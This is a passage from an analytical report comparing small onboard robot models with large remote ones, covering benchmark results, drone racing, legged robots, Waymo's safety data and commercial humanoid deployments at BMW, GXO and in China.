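Onboard computing can also weaken the loop, because a robot that keeps its images private gives the shared model nothing to learn from. In the 96-robot experiment, people had to judge every attempt and put the objects back. A customer's home has no operator to do this, so a home robot would need to recognise its own failures and learn from tasks that nobody resets.

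## Tests of small local models against large remote ones

A model small enough for a robot to carry may be less capable than one that needs a datacentre. Researchers measure the difference by giving both kinds of model the same tasks. Small models perform almost as well as large ones on tasks they were specifically trained for. Large models do better in unfamiliar places and on new tasks, but the most versatile are still very slow.

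### Google DeepMind's local and flagship models

In June 2025, Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics On-Device with Gemini Robotics, then its flagship model. The approximate success rates below come from charts that Parada published. The generalization tests varied the scene's appearance, the instruction's meaning and the required movements, and each range covers all three.

| Test | Best earlier on-device model | On-Device | Flagship |
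|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 11–36% | 52–74% | 60–75% |
| Seven new dexterous tasks, after training on fewer than 100 examples | 53% | 68% | 80% |

On the new tasks, On-Device failed about 1.6 times as often as the flagship, trailing it by 12 percentage points. But it beat the earlier on-device model by 15 points, and by much more in the generalization tests. Better small models can evidently recover much of the ability lost to their smaller size. Parada still pointed developers to the flagship for the best results on very unfamiliar tasks or complex instructions.

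Google DeepMind chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. The announcement doesn't give the size of either model, so the results can't show how much ability a model loses for a given reduction in size.

On-Device 2 followed in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, it can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. Google DeepMind (2026) tested this on two robots that were absent from both versions' original training. On the small SO-101 arm, On-Device 2 had a success rate of 53.3%, compared with 6.7% for the first version. On a robot from the company Dexmate, its success rate was 75.6%, compared with 33.3% for the first version.

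The SO-101 percentages match 8 and 1 successes in 15 attempts. If each model made 15 attempts, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 70 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. However, the test compares two local models and doesn't show how far On-Device 2 trails the flagship. Google DeepMind has since released a newer flagship, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Only selected testers can use On-Device 2.

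### DreamZero in unfamiliar places

Nvidia's DreamZero offers better evidence that larger models bring new abilities. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built this 14-billion-parameter world action model from one that generates video. It had therefore learned how objects move from web videos before it received any robot data. Its calculation has two parts, which a single network does together:

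P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | video, past)

Here "past" means the camera images so far, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The first part predicts video of the next 1.6 seconds, and the second works out which motor commands would produce that video. After the robot carries out those commands, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so errors in the video do not build up.

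The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a wheeled two-armed robot. They trained two smaller VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same data, though both had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. They tested all three with new objects in new places. They ran a separate test on a single Franka arm, using a public dataset. The scores are the average share of each task that the robot completed.

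| Test | DreamZero | Better of the two VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, AgiBot G1 | 62% | 27% |
| New tasks, AgiBot G1 | 40% | 16% |
| New tasks, Franka arm | 49% | 33% |

The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin, with a score of 86%. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction, which earned them partial credit.

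Partial credit also makes DreamZero look more useful than it is. On the Franka arm, it fully completed 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and DreamZero is not ready for unsupervised work when it fails more than three-quarters of the time.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of model size from that of learning from video. After a shorter period of training, the 14-billion-parameter version of DreamZero scored 50% on simple pick-and-place tasks, while a 5-billion-parameter version scored 21%. The smaller model's videos more often showed impossible events, which led to wrong movements. VLAs of both sizes, trained on the same data without any earlier robot training, scored 0%, so in this experiment only the video model benefited from being larger. If small video models improve, a model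 running on the robot could gain some of DreamZero's advantage, a possibility that Ye and colleagues also raise.

DreamZero also adapted quickly to a different two-armed robot, learning to control it from 55 recordings totaling about 30 minutes. It could then pick up objects that were not in those recordings. The two robots had similar grippers, which probably made this easier. Both small and large models can therefore adapt quickly.

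### How much of DreamZero's slowness is software

DreamZero at first took about 5.7 seconds per call on one datacentre processor. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven calls a second, on two GB200 chips. They split the calculation between them, reused intermediate results, stored numbers in 4 bits and reduced the number of denoising steps.

Running DreamZero in fewer steps can make the robot worse at its task. With four steps, it completed 83% of a table-clearing task on average, but with one step it completed 52%. A version trained specifically to work in one step completed 74%. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so the benefit of the special training is uncertain, but the drop from 83% to 52% is probably real. This drop casts doubt on Chiam and colleagues' estimate that one B300 could serve seven robots, because they cut DreamZero to one step without retraining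 it.

DreamZero might also be usable on a Jetson Thor, although Pohland and colleagues measured 19.3 seconds per call there. The second processor contributed less than a factor of two to the total 38-fold speed-up on GB200s. If the other changes sped up Thor as much as they did the GB200s, a call would take about one second, less than the 1.6 seconds of motion it produces. That estimate is optimistic because the version tested on Thor may already have included some of the changes. Even at one second per call, the robot would react too slowly for moving objects.

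### A general-purpose model in control of a robot

In September 2026, researchers began to control robots with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that runs in datacentres. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, used it to make a Unitree G1 humanoid tidy a kitchen that the robot had not been in before. Humanoids often have a large model for planning, a VLA that turns the plan into movements and a controller that carries them out. HomeBody has no VLA. It works as follows:

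1. The robot explores the room and records video and laser scans, while Astra chooses where it should go.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which keeps track of places the robot can no longer see.
3. When someone gives an instruction, Astra chooses from five skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of a drawer.
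4. Each skill reports whether it worked, and Astra chooses the next one.

In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person asked for some forgotten medicine, and the robot fetched it from a drawer out of view. Neither required training in that kitchen. However, Astra could use only the skills the researchers had prepared, and two filmed successes don't show how often the system fails.

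The videos also make the robot look faster than it is. Most clips of individual skills run at 1.25 times normal speed, but the clip of the robot taking something out of a drawer reaches 14 times normal speed. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the tasks took a long time.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports Astra's success rates on eight real robots. The researchers gave it no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for picking up or inserting objects, though people wrote some guidance. Attempts could normally last up to an hour.

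| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Picking up and dropping an object with a Unitree G1 | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with a single Franka arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other tests. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It can determine what to do in a wide range of situations, but has much more trouble with precise contact.

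In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the gripper holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra moved the other arm so that its camera could see the vase, and then inserted the flower. VLAs rarely learn to move a camera for a better view because the people who record their training data can see the scene themselves and have no reason to do so.

But Astra is far too slow for much ordinary work. On the G1, it spent about 90% of each run deciding what to do, and one attempt to move an object took more than an hour. In a simulated kitchen where time kept passing during the calculations, it correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the egg had charred by the time the burner was off about 90 seconds later. 机器之心 reported that an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 Hz lasted five seconds because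 the model could not keep up.

### Where small models keep up

Training on a specific job can remove much of a large model's advantage. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and the smaller VLAs on 33 hours of shirt folding, 40 hours of table clearing and 12 hours of packing fruit into a bag. The best VLA then did about as well as DreamZero at the first two tasks, even in a new place, and DreamZero was clearly better only at packing fruit. Each task had only ten attempts, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, based on these results, a company whose robots only fold shirts would have little reason to pay for two GB200s.

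With the right training and design, a small model can also outperform a much larger one. Physical Intelligence's robots, controlled by π0.5, plugged in network cables, while Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug. The two tests used different plugs and robots, and π0.5 ran on a remote computer in the cable test, though it is small enough to run on a Thor. DynamicVLA, which is even smaller, caught moving objects far more often than π0.5.

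Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, which is called distillation. The large model does a task many times, and the small one learns to reproduce its successful actions. Speed matters much less during this training, because a simulator can pause while the large model works out what to do.

Using Astra to produce training examples for a small model could cost little for simple tasks. On LIBERO-Long++, a set of long simulated household tasks, Astra used about a million tokens and nearly an hour per attempt, and succeeded more than 97% of the time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* puts the price at roughly a dollar per million tokens. Two hundred successful examples, about as many as On-Device 2 needs to learn a new robot, would therefore cost a little over $200, and a company could produce many in parallel. A small model trained on them might then do the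 task in seconds without a network. But examples from a simulator may not work on a real robot, and Astra can't produce examples of tasks it can't do, such as inserting a plug.

### How far to trust the scores

Many comparisons of robot models rely on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. Developers train a model on recorded examples and test it on the same tasks with the objects starting in slightly different places. π0.5 succeeds almost every time, which leaves little room for a larger model to score higher. A model can also score highly by repeating movements it has memorised.

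LIBERO-PRO, one of the altered versions of the LIBERO benchmark, changes the objects, their positions and the wording of the instructions. Models that score highly on the original tasks often do much worse on the altered ones, which suggests that they learned the particular scenes more than the skill. A high score on the original LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a small model will work well in a customer's home.

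Astra scored above 95% on LIBERO-PRO and two versions of it with longer tasks, but it had considerable help. Before the test, it studied the available training material and wrote itself notes, which for most benchmarks included example movements and small programs. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave it time to detect a mistake and try again.

The extra steps matter most on difficult tasks. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes precise work with two arms, they roughly tripled Astra's success rate, to 81.9%. The usual limit there allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing, and the simulator paused while it computed. Tests like this don't count computing time, so they favour large, slow remote models over small, fast local ones.

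The definition of success can also be arbitrary. In one test from another benchmark, the instruction is to put three condiments in a box, but the software also requires two of the bottles to stand upright, so a robot can follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

RoboArena avoids some of these problems by using real robots and human judges. Researchers at several universities choose their own tasks and run two models one after the other without knowing which is which. They then record which did better. From many such comparisons, a statistical model gives each robot model a score s, so that

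chance that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, judges should prefer A three times out of four. The variety of tasks makes it hard for developers to train for the test, and blind judging prevents favouritism. Ye and colleagues released software for testing DreamZero in RoboArena, so other laboratories can check its performance.

Small differences in the ranking are still unreliable. If judges prefer one model 60% of the time, a test needs about 190 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The score also doesn't account for the size or price of the computer. A model that runs on a Thor might be the better choice for a home robot even if it ranks just below one that needs two GB200s.

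### Using a small and a large model together

Astra and π0.5 have complementary strengths, so combining them should help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested several ways to combine them on RoboDojo, without the extra steps. The researchers had already trained π0.5 on the benchmark.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens used by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 7% | None |
| Astra alone | 16% | 2.6 million |
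| Astra sets goals, π0.5 carries them out | 6% | 0.4 million |
| Astra checks π0.5's actions four at a time | 26% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 30% | 9.6 million |
| Astra checks π0.5's actions, after studying demonstrations | 54% | 19.3 million |

The best combination succeeded almost twice as often as Astra did alone with the same demonstrations. This is strong evidence that a small robot model can contribute something that a very large general model lacks. But the combination was expensive, at about $19 per attempt if the token counts are averages per attempt.

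In the third row, setting goals for π0.5 did not help at all, which is discouraging for split designs in which the remote model only sends an occasional plan. But π0.5 rarely succeeded at these tasks by itself, and a good plan is little use to a robot that can't carry out the steps. HomeBody's skills were reliable enough for Astra to tidy a kitchen by choosing among them, so the occasional-plan design may work once the local model is good enough at the individual movements.

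The evidence favours a small local model for a robot that repeats the same few jobs, if the model is trained on those jobs. A large remote model is more likely to succeed at unfamiliar requests, provided that the scene doesn't change while it computes a response. Combining the two can work better than using either alone, but in these experiments the large model had to check the small one so often that the robot lost most of the benefit of fast local control.

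A more practical robot would call the large model only when the small one had trouble. It would have to detect that something had gone wrong, which even Astra does unreliably. In one RoboDojo task, Astra wrongly identified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

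## Drones, legged robots and cars that run their own networks

Racing drones, walking robots and driverless taxis already depend on neural networks that run on board. These machines are the strongest evidence that fast onboard computing can make new uses for robots possible. But each does one kind of work, and the networks that control drones or legs are thousands of times smaller than a vision-language-action model (VLA).

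### Swift

Drone-racing pilots wear headsets that show live video from the drone's camera, and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Swift carried a Jetson TX2, an early Nvidia computer for robots. The computer ran a network that found the corners of the gates in each camera image in 40 milliseconds. Other software combined the corners with motion-sensor readings and a map of the track to estimate the drone's position.

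A second network turned this estimate into flight commands. Its input was 31 numbers describing the drone's motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It had two layers of 128 neurons and four outputs, for a total of about 21,000 parameters, while π0 has more than 150,000 times as many.

The flight network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. After each step, the software calculated a reward:

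reward = progress towards the gate + bonus for facing the gate + bonus for smooth commands − penalty for crashing

Progress is how much closer the drone gets to the gate in one step, so nobody had to judge the flights. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 100 drones at a time, and a single workstation ran 100 million steps in 50 minutes.

A network trained only in a simulator often fails on a real machine, because no simulator is exact. The researchers corrected theirs with a small amount of real data:

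1. The drone flew the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while cameras around the hall measured its true position.
2. The researchers worked out how far the simulator's predictions and the drone's own position estimates were from the truth.
3. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

The correction was essential. Three rival methods that did not use the real data could not finish a single lap when the researchers made the simulated flight conditions or sensor errors realistic.

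Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. That is 15 wins in 25 races, and a fair coin flipped 25 times would come up heads at least 15 times about one time in five, so the races show that Swift was about as good as the champions but not that it was better. It set the fastest time, by half a second. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, and the other two came from flying too slowly.

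Fast reactions explain only part of Swift's speed. Its delay from sensing to acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner than they did, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead. Swift also flew tighter turns, perhaps because its training rewarded a fast course overall, while people plan only about one gate ahead.

### The Abu Dhabi races of 2025 and 2026

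Swift raced on a track where its developers had already measured its flights with external cameras. In April 2025, the organizers of a competition in Abu Dhabi banned such help and gave every team the same drone with one camera, a motion sensor and a Jetson Orin NX. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial and then a knockout tournament that included three human world champions (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*).

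Their drone flew two laps in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, though some pilots had little reason to hurry because their opponents had already crashed. The official results list no finishing time for either drone in the final, so that race apparently did not test speed over the full course.

MonoRace splits the work between two computers. The Orin NX finds the gates in 90 images a second. A network with three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 parameters sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The network needs only about 10 million arithmetic operations a second, so it runs on the flight controller, a 480 MHz chip like those in ordinary gadgets.

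The Delft team trained the flight network entirely in simulation. They used domain randomization, which changes the simulated drone from one flight to the next, whereas Swift's developers had measured their simulator's errors. For most of their networks, the Delft team varied properties such as motor strength and air resistance by 40 to 50%. A network that can fly all these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one, even if nobody knows its exact properties.

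Real lap times closely matched the simulated ones, but the simulator was worse at predicting crashes because it did not reproduce the errors that the vision software makes in real flight. In sharp turns, for example, the drone's acceleration sensor exceeded its 16 g range and gave false readings, which caused two crashes in the first four flights of one network. Bahnam and colleagues had the software replace implausible readings with accelerations calculated from the drone's motor speeds, and the next three flights succeeded.

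The drone also has to correct for the delay in its camera images. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, it travels almost half a metre in 17 milliseconds, the delay the researchers assumed for each image. The software works out where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then updates that position using motion-sensor readings taken since. In simulation, this cut the average position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. This correction is easier than predicting a scene for a robot arm, because the gates don't move.

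The result depended much more on software than on the chip. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's entry, which reached 43 km/h in the time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the same type of drone.

A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026. He beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, according to the institute's own account, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that the autonomous drone set the quickest lap of the championship, at 12.03 seconds. Kim often let it take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. Human pilots can sometimes recover after hitting a gate, but the institute's drone could not. Its developers also blamed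 unfamiliar lighting and the disturbed air behind other drones.

Crashes are still common among autonomous racers. The most reliable of the Delft networks finished 88% of its 43 flights, although most of its failures came from hardware faults or unfinished software. At that rate, a drone would fly nine races without a crash only about a third of the time. MonoRace cannot detect other drones, and it hit one in a four-drone race in 2025. When four autonomous drones raced together in January 2026, only one completed the course.

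These drones also rely on knowing the course. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace flew without a preloaded map, but its software compares each image with a map of the gates and expects every gate to be rectangular. The AI Grand Prix, a 2026 competition founded by the defence company Anduril, did not reveal the exact positions of the gates. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports that about 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached the semi-final in California. A team from Kazakhstan flew at full speed and hit the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys came ninth by finding one gate, flying carefully through it and then looking for the next.

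### Whether these sports need an onboard computer

Drone racing supports the premise that speed matters. At 28 metres per second, a drone travels 1.1 metres in the 40 milliseconds the autonomous system Swift takes to react, and 6.2 metres in the 220 milliseconds a human pilot takes.

The races are weaker evidence for the network premise, because the human pilots fly remotely. They see the course through a radio video link, send commands back the same way, and still won in 2026. The Abu Dhabi rules required onboard computing, so the races could not test whether the same neural network would do worse on a computer beside the track. A fast local link might add only a few milliseconds of delay.

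The practical advantage is greater where a radio link fails or cannot reach, because a drone that flies itself can continue without contact. The founders of Remānguys began with low-delay video streaming for games, then considered drones in war, where pilots are scarce and have to stay within radio range. They concluded that it would be better to remove the pilot. Bahnam and colleagues also expect military uses, but hope the main benefit will be civilian drones that fly further on each battery charge, since today's autonomous drones usually fly too slowly to use energy efficiently.

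Table tennis robots do not yet provide evidence for onboard computing. The π0.5 experiments ran on laptop and desktop graphics cards, and a robot that plays at a table can be wired to a nearby computer, so it has little need to carry one.

### Legged robots

A walking robot needs onboard computing more than a racing drone does, because it has to keep its balance whenever it is switched on, even where the connection is bad. Usually, a small neural network receives the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the direction the robot should go. It outputs a target angle for every joint, typically about 50 times a second, and simple motor controllers, which update much more often, move the joints towards those targets.

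Such a network is easy to run. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a network with 48 inputs and layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons has about 190,000 parameters. At 50 decisions a second, it needs about 19 million arithmetic operations a second, which even a cheap processor can manage. Planning the movements of a whole humanoid takes more computation, but Nvidia reports 12 milliseconds per pass on a Jetson Orin, or about 80 passes a second.

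Developers train legged robots much as they train the drones, with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. The software rewards each robot for moving at the requested speed and penalises it for falling or wasting energy. Developers also vary the ground's friction, the body's weight and the motors' strength, and push the robots at random, so the network learns to recover from disturbances in general instead of memorising one way of walking.

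A robot that has started to tip over has only a fraction of a second to move its foot. A Wi-Fi delay of 50 milliseconds would make it miss two or three decisions, and a large remote model such as GPT-6 Astra is far too slow. But the network that keeps the robot upright only controls movement, so something else has to decide where the robot should go and what it should do there.

### Driverless taxis

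Driverless cars are the best commercial example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, or about 550,000 a day, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

The car makes its driving decisions on board because even a short loss of connection would be dangerous. At 65 miles per hour, it moves at 29 metres per second, about as fast as MonoRace. The slowest cloud connection that Jiang and colleagues modelled has a delay of 273 milliseconds, so the car would travel 8 metres before it responded. Good connections are far faster, but a one-second dropout would still leave the car without new instructions for 29 metres. A taxi service also can't choose routes that always have good coverage.

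Waymo's remote staff can still advise its cars, for example on how to get around a blocked road, while each car's own computer steers and brakes. A robot with a slow remote planner and a fast onboard controller divides the work in the same way. If advice arrives late, the car can stop safely and wait, though it may hold up traffic. Waymo's safety record is therefore for cars with human advisers, although the advisers cannot react fast enough to prevent most collisions.

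Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

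Waymo has a stake in these comparisons, so an independent study is more convincing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its finding of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate works out to about 64 crashes, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for a gap that wide.

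The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to interpret than data for human drivers. For instance, people often don't report minor crashes, and a comparison has to cover similar roads for both. Results can also vary by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the overall finding. Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths precisely, because American drivers average just over one fatal accident per 100 million miles.

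Crash totals can also make a growing service look more dangerous than it is. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes per mile fell and that most were minor.

Of the machines in this section, these cars come closest to what supporters of onboard computing predict. They do useful work among the public, they drive better than people do, and they could not drive safely if their networks ran on a distant server. But a car can carry a large computer more easily than most robots can. Its battery is far bigger than a humanoid's, and a few hundred extra watts make little difference to its range.

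### Why the same approach is harder with objects

The table compares these machines with π0. The parameter counts for the drones and the walking robot cover only the network that controls movement. The walking robot is the illustrative one described above.

| Machine | Parameters | Decisions per second | Main source of training data | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 21,000 | Camera runs at 30 images a second | Simulation, plus 50 seconds of real flight | Racing on one track |
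| MonoRace | About 10,000 | 500 | Simulation | Racing on one track |
| Walking robot | About 190,000 | 50 | Simulation | Moving in a requested direction |
| Waymo's cars | Not published | Not published | Driving logs and simulation | Driving in chosen cities |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | About 2 calls, each giving 25 executed actions | 10,000 hours of demonstrations | 68 tasks in training |

Small networks are enough for flying and walking because a few numbers can describe the situation. The MonoRace simulator represents the drone with 17 numbers, such as its position, speed and rotation, and predicts its motion with equations that contain 30 constants. So few numbers can't describe a crumpled shirt or a full dishwasher, so a robot that handles such things has to work from images, which is one reason its model needs billions of parameters.

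The drone results also fit Goldberg's view that simulation suits flying better than handling objects. When Bahnam and colleagues changed all the constants by up to 30%, their networks still completed about 90% of simulated flights. A position error of 10 centimetres is usually harmless when a drone flies through a gate 1.5 metres wide, but a robot pushing a plug into a socket can be off by only a few millimetres.

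Contact widens the difference between these machines and robots that handle objects. Drones and cars should touch nothing except the road, so their simulators can treat almost any other contact as a failure and end the run. Legged robots have to touch the ground, but it is usually firm and stays in place, and a robot whose foot slips can correct itself with the next step. A robot that handles objects has to push, squeeze and slide things that move or change shape when it touches them, and it can't correct some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

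Cars do without a perfect simulator because they have so much real data. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 13.6 million hours, or 27 times the half-million hours of recordings used to train GEN-1. This is the data flywheel Goldberg describes. A robot that can't yet do paid work has no such supply, and its data would have to cover far more kinds of activity than driving.

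Finally, software can measure success in racing, walking and driving. It can calculate how close a drone is to the next gate or whether a robot has fallen, so the machine can practise millions of times without people judging and resetting each attempt, as they had to in the phone-packing experiment.

The approach can still handle part of a general-purpose robot's control. A humanoid can use a small network trained in simulation to walk and keep its balance, while a larger model decides what to pick up and how to hold it. The small network already runs fast enough on inexpensive hardware, so better onboard chips would mainly help the larger model.

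## Records of general-purpose robots at work

Robots that use learned models to handle objects now work in a few factories, warehouses and homes. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that build them, which often publish the hours worked or items moved but rarely how often a person had to help. These records still give a rough idea of how much the robots do and what limits them.

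### Robots shipped and robots working

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports these figures from Counterpoint. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues. Robots that entertain visitors at these venues may never need to pick anything up.

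Far fewer humanoids do useful manual work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots* (Trock, 2026) put the number in operation in China alone at tens of thousands by June. Shipments had grown by then, but the two counts probably also use different definitions, since a humanoid that dances in a shopping centre is in operation but isn't doing manual work.

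Even the larger figures are small compared with the total number of industrial robots. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that about five million industrial robots of all types, including machines that repeat fixed routines, were at work in 2025.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's most detailed record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 humanoid spent about 11 months. The robot placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and other robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked ten-hour weekday shifts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

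These totals give a rough estimate of the robot's speed. Each cycle used three parts, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that is about one cycle every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't prove that it was too slow. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. Since Figure mentions six months of daily running, probably only one robot worked at a time, though the company does not give the number.

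Figure aimed to load correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but it published only these targets, not the results. It identified the forearm as the part that failed most often and redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, according to Salvador. In its account, Figure does not say which model controlled the robot or where that model ran.

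The newer Figure 03 has a harder job at the same plant. It takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and gives no hours, speeds or intervention rates. In *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the application and would not give target quantities. The robot runs its AI onboard and can work for four to five hours before charging. A second robot then takes over, so one workstation may need two.

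BMW is also testing humanoids in Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). No published data compares Figure 03's speed with a person's, but Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that in August people were still faster than the humanoids in car factories.

### Agility's Digit

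Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has a longer record. It moves plastic totes from mobile robots to conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, and that Agility counts more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customer programmes. Agility combines conventional control software with learned skills, so Digit's record is only partly a test of learned models.

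GXO signed its commercial agreement in June 2024, and 100,000 totes over the 28 months from then to October 2026 come to about 170 per working day. Agility's slides list three robots at the site. A person taking 20 seconds per tote, an assumed figure, could move 170 in about an hour. The robots' true rate may be higher, because "more than 100,000" is a minimum and GXO may not have updated it.

Agility reports accuracy of about 98% "while on-task" at GXO, which excludes time when the robot was not working. Nexithon Technologies points out that nobody publishes the figures a buyer would want most: how many totes each robot moves in an hour, how long each one has worked, how much of the time it is available and how often someone has to help it.

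Even the number of robots is uncertain. The parts supplier Schaeffler said in July that three of Agility's Digit robots worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary had contracted for seven by April and was deploying three. Crowe (2026) reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Digit was at nine customer sites, but Nexithon Technologies describes the nine as "committed" facilities, which may include some where no robot has started work. The Robot Report said Digit was in commercial trials, while Agility spoke of active commercial deployments.

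Agility's revenue also suggests that few robots are doing paid work. The company took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, after about $1.8 million in all of 2025. Its managers have told investors that one robot might bring in about $500,000 over five years, or $50,000 every six months. At that rate, about three and a half robots would account for the first-half revenue. Agility may charge less for trials, in which case more robots were working. Its revenue is far below its operating expenses, which GeekWire puts at about $111 million for 2025.

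GXO has not yet made a return on its humanoids, and its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, expects that to take a couple more years. But the company plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027. GXO already knows the robot's faults, so its repeat order is good evidence that it sees some promise in Digit, though not that Digit already saves money.

### Factories and public venues in China

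Chinese companies ship humanoids in much larger numbers. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 14,000 robots in the first three quarters of 2026, with 43% of worldwide shipments in the first half and 28.8% in the third quarter. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, attributes about 50% of Chinese demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations. These figures don't measure how many hours the robots work or how often people help them.

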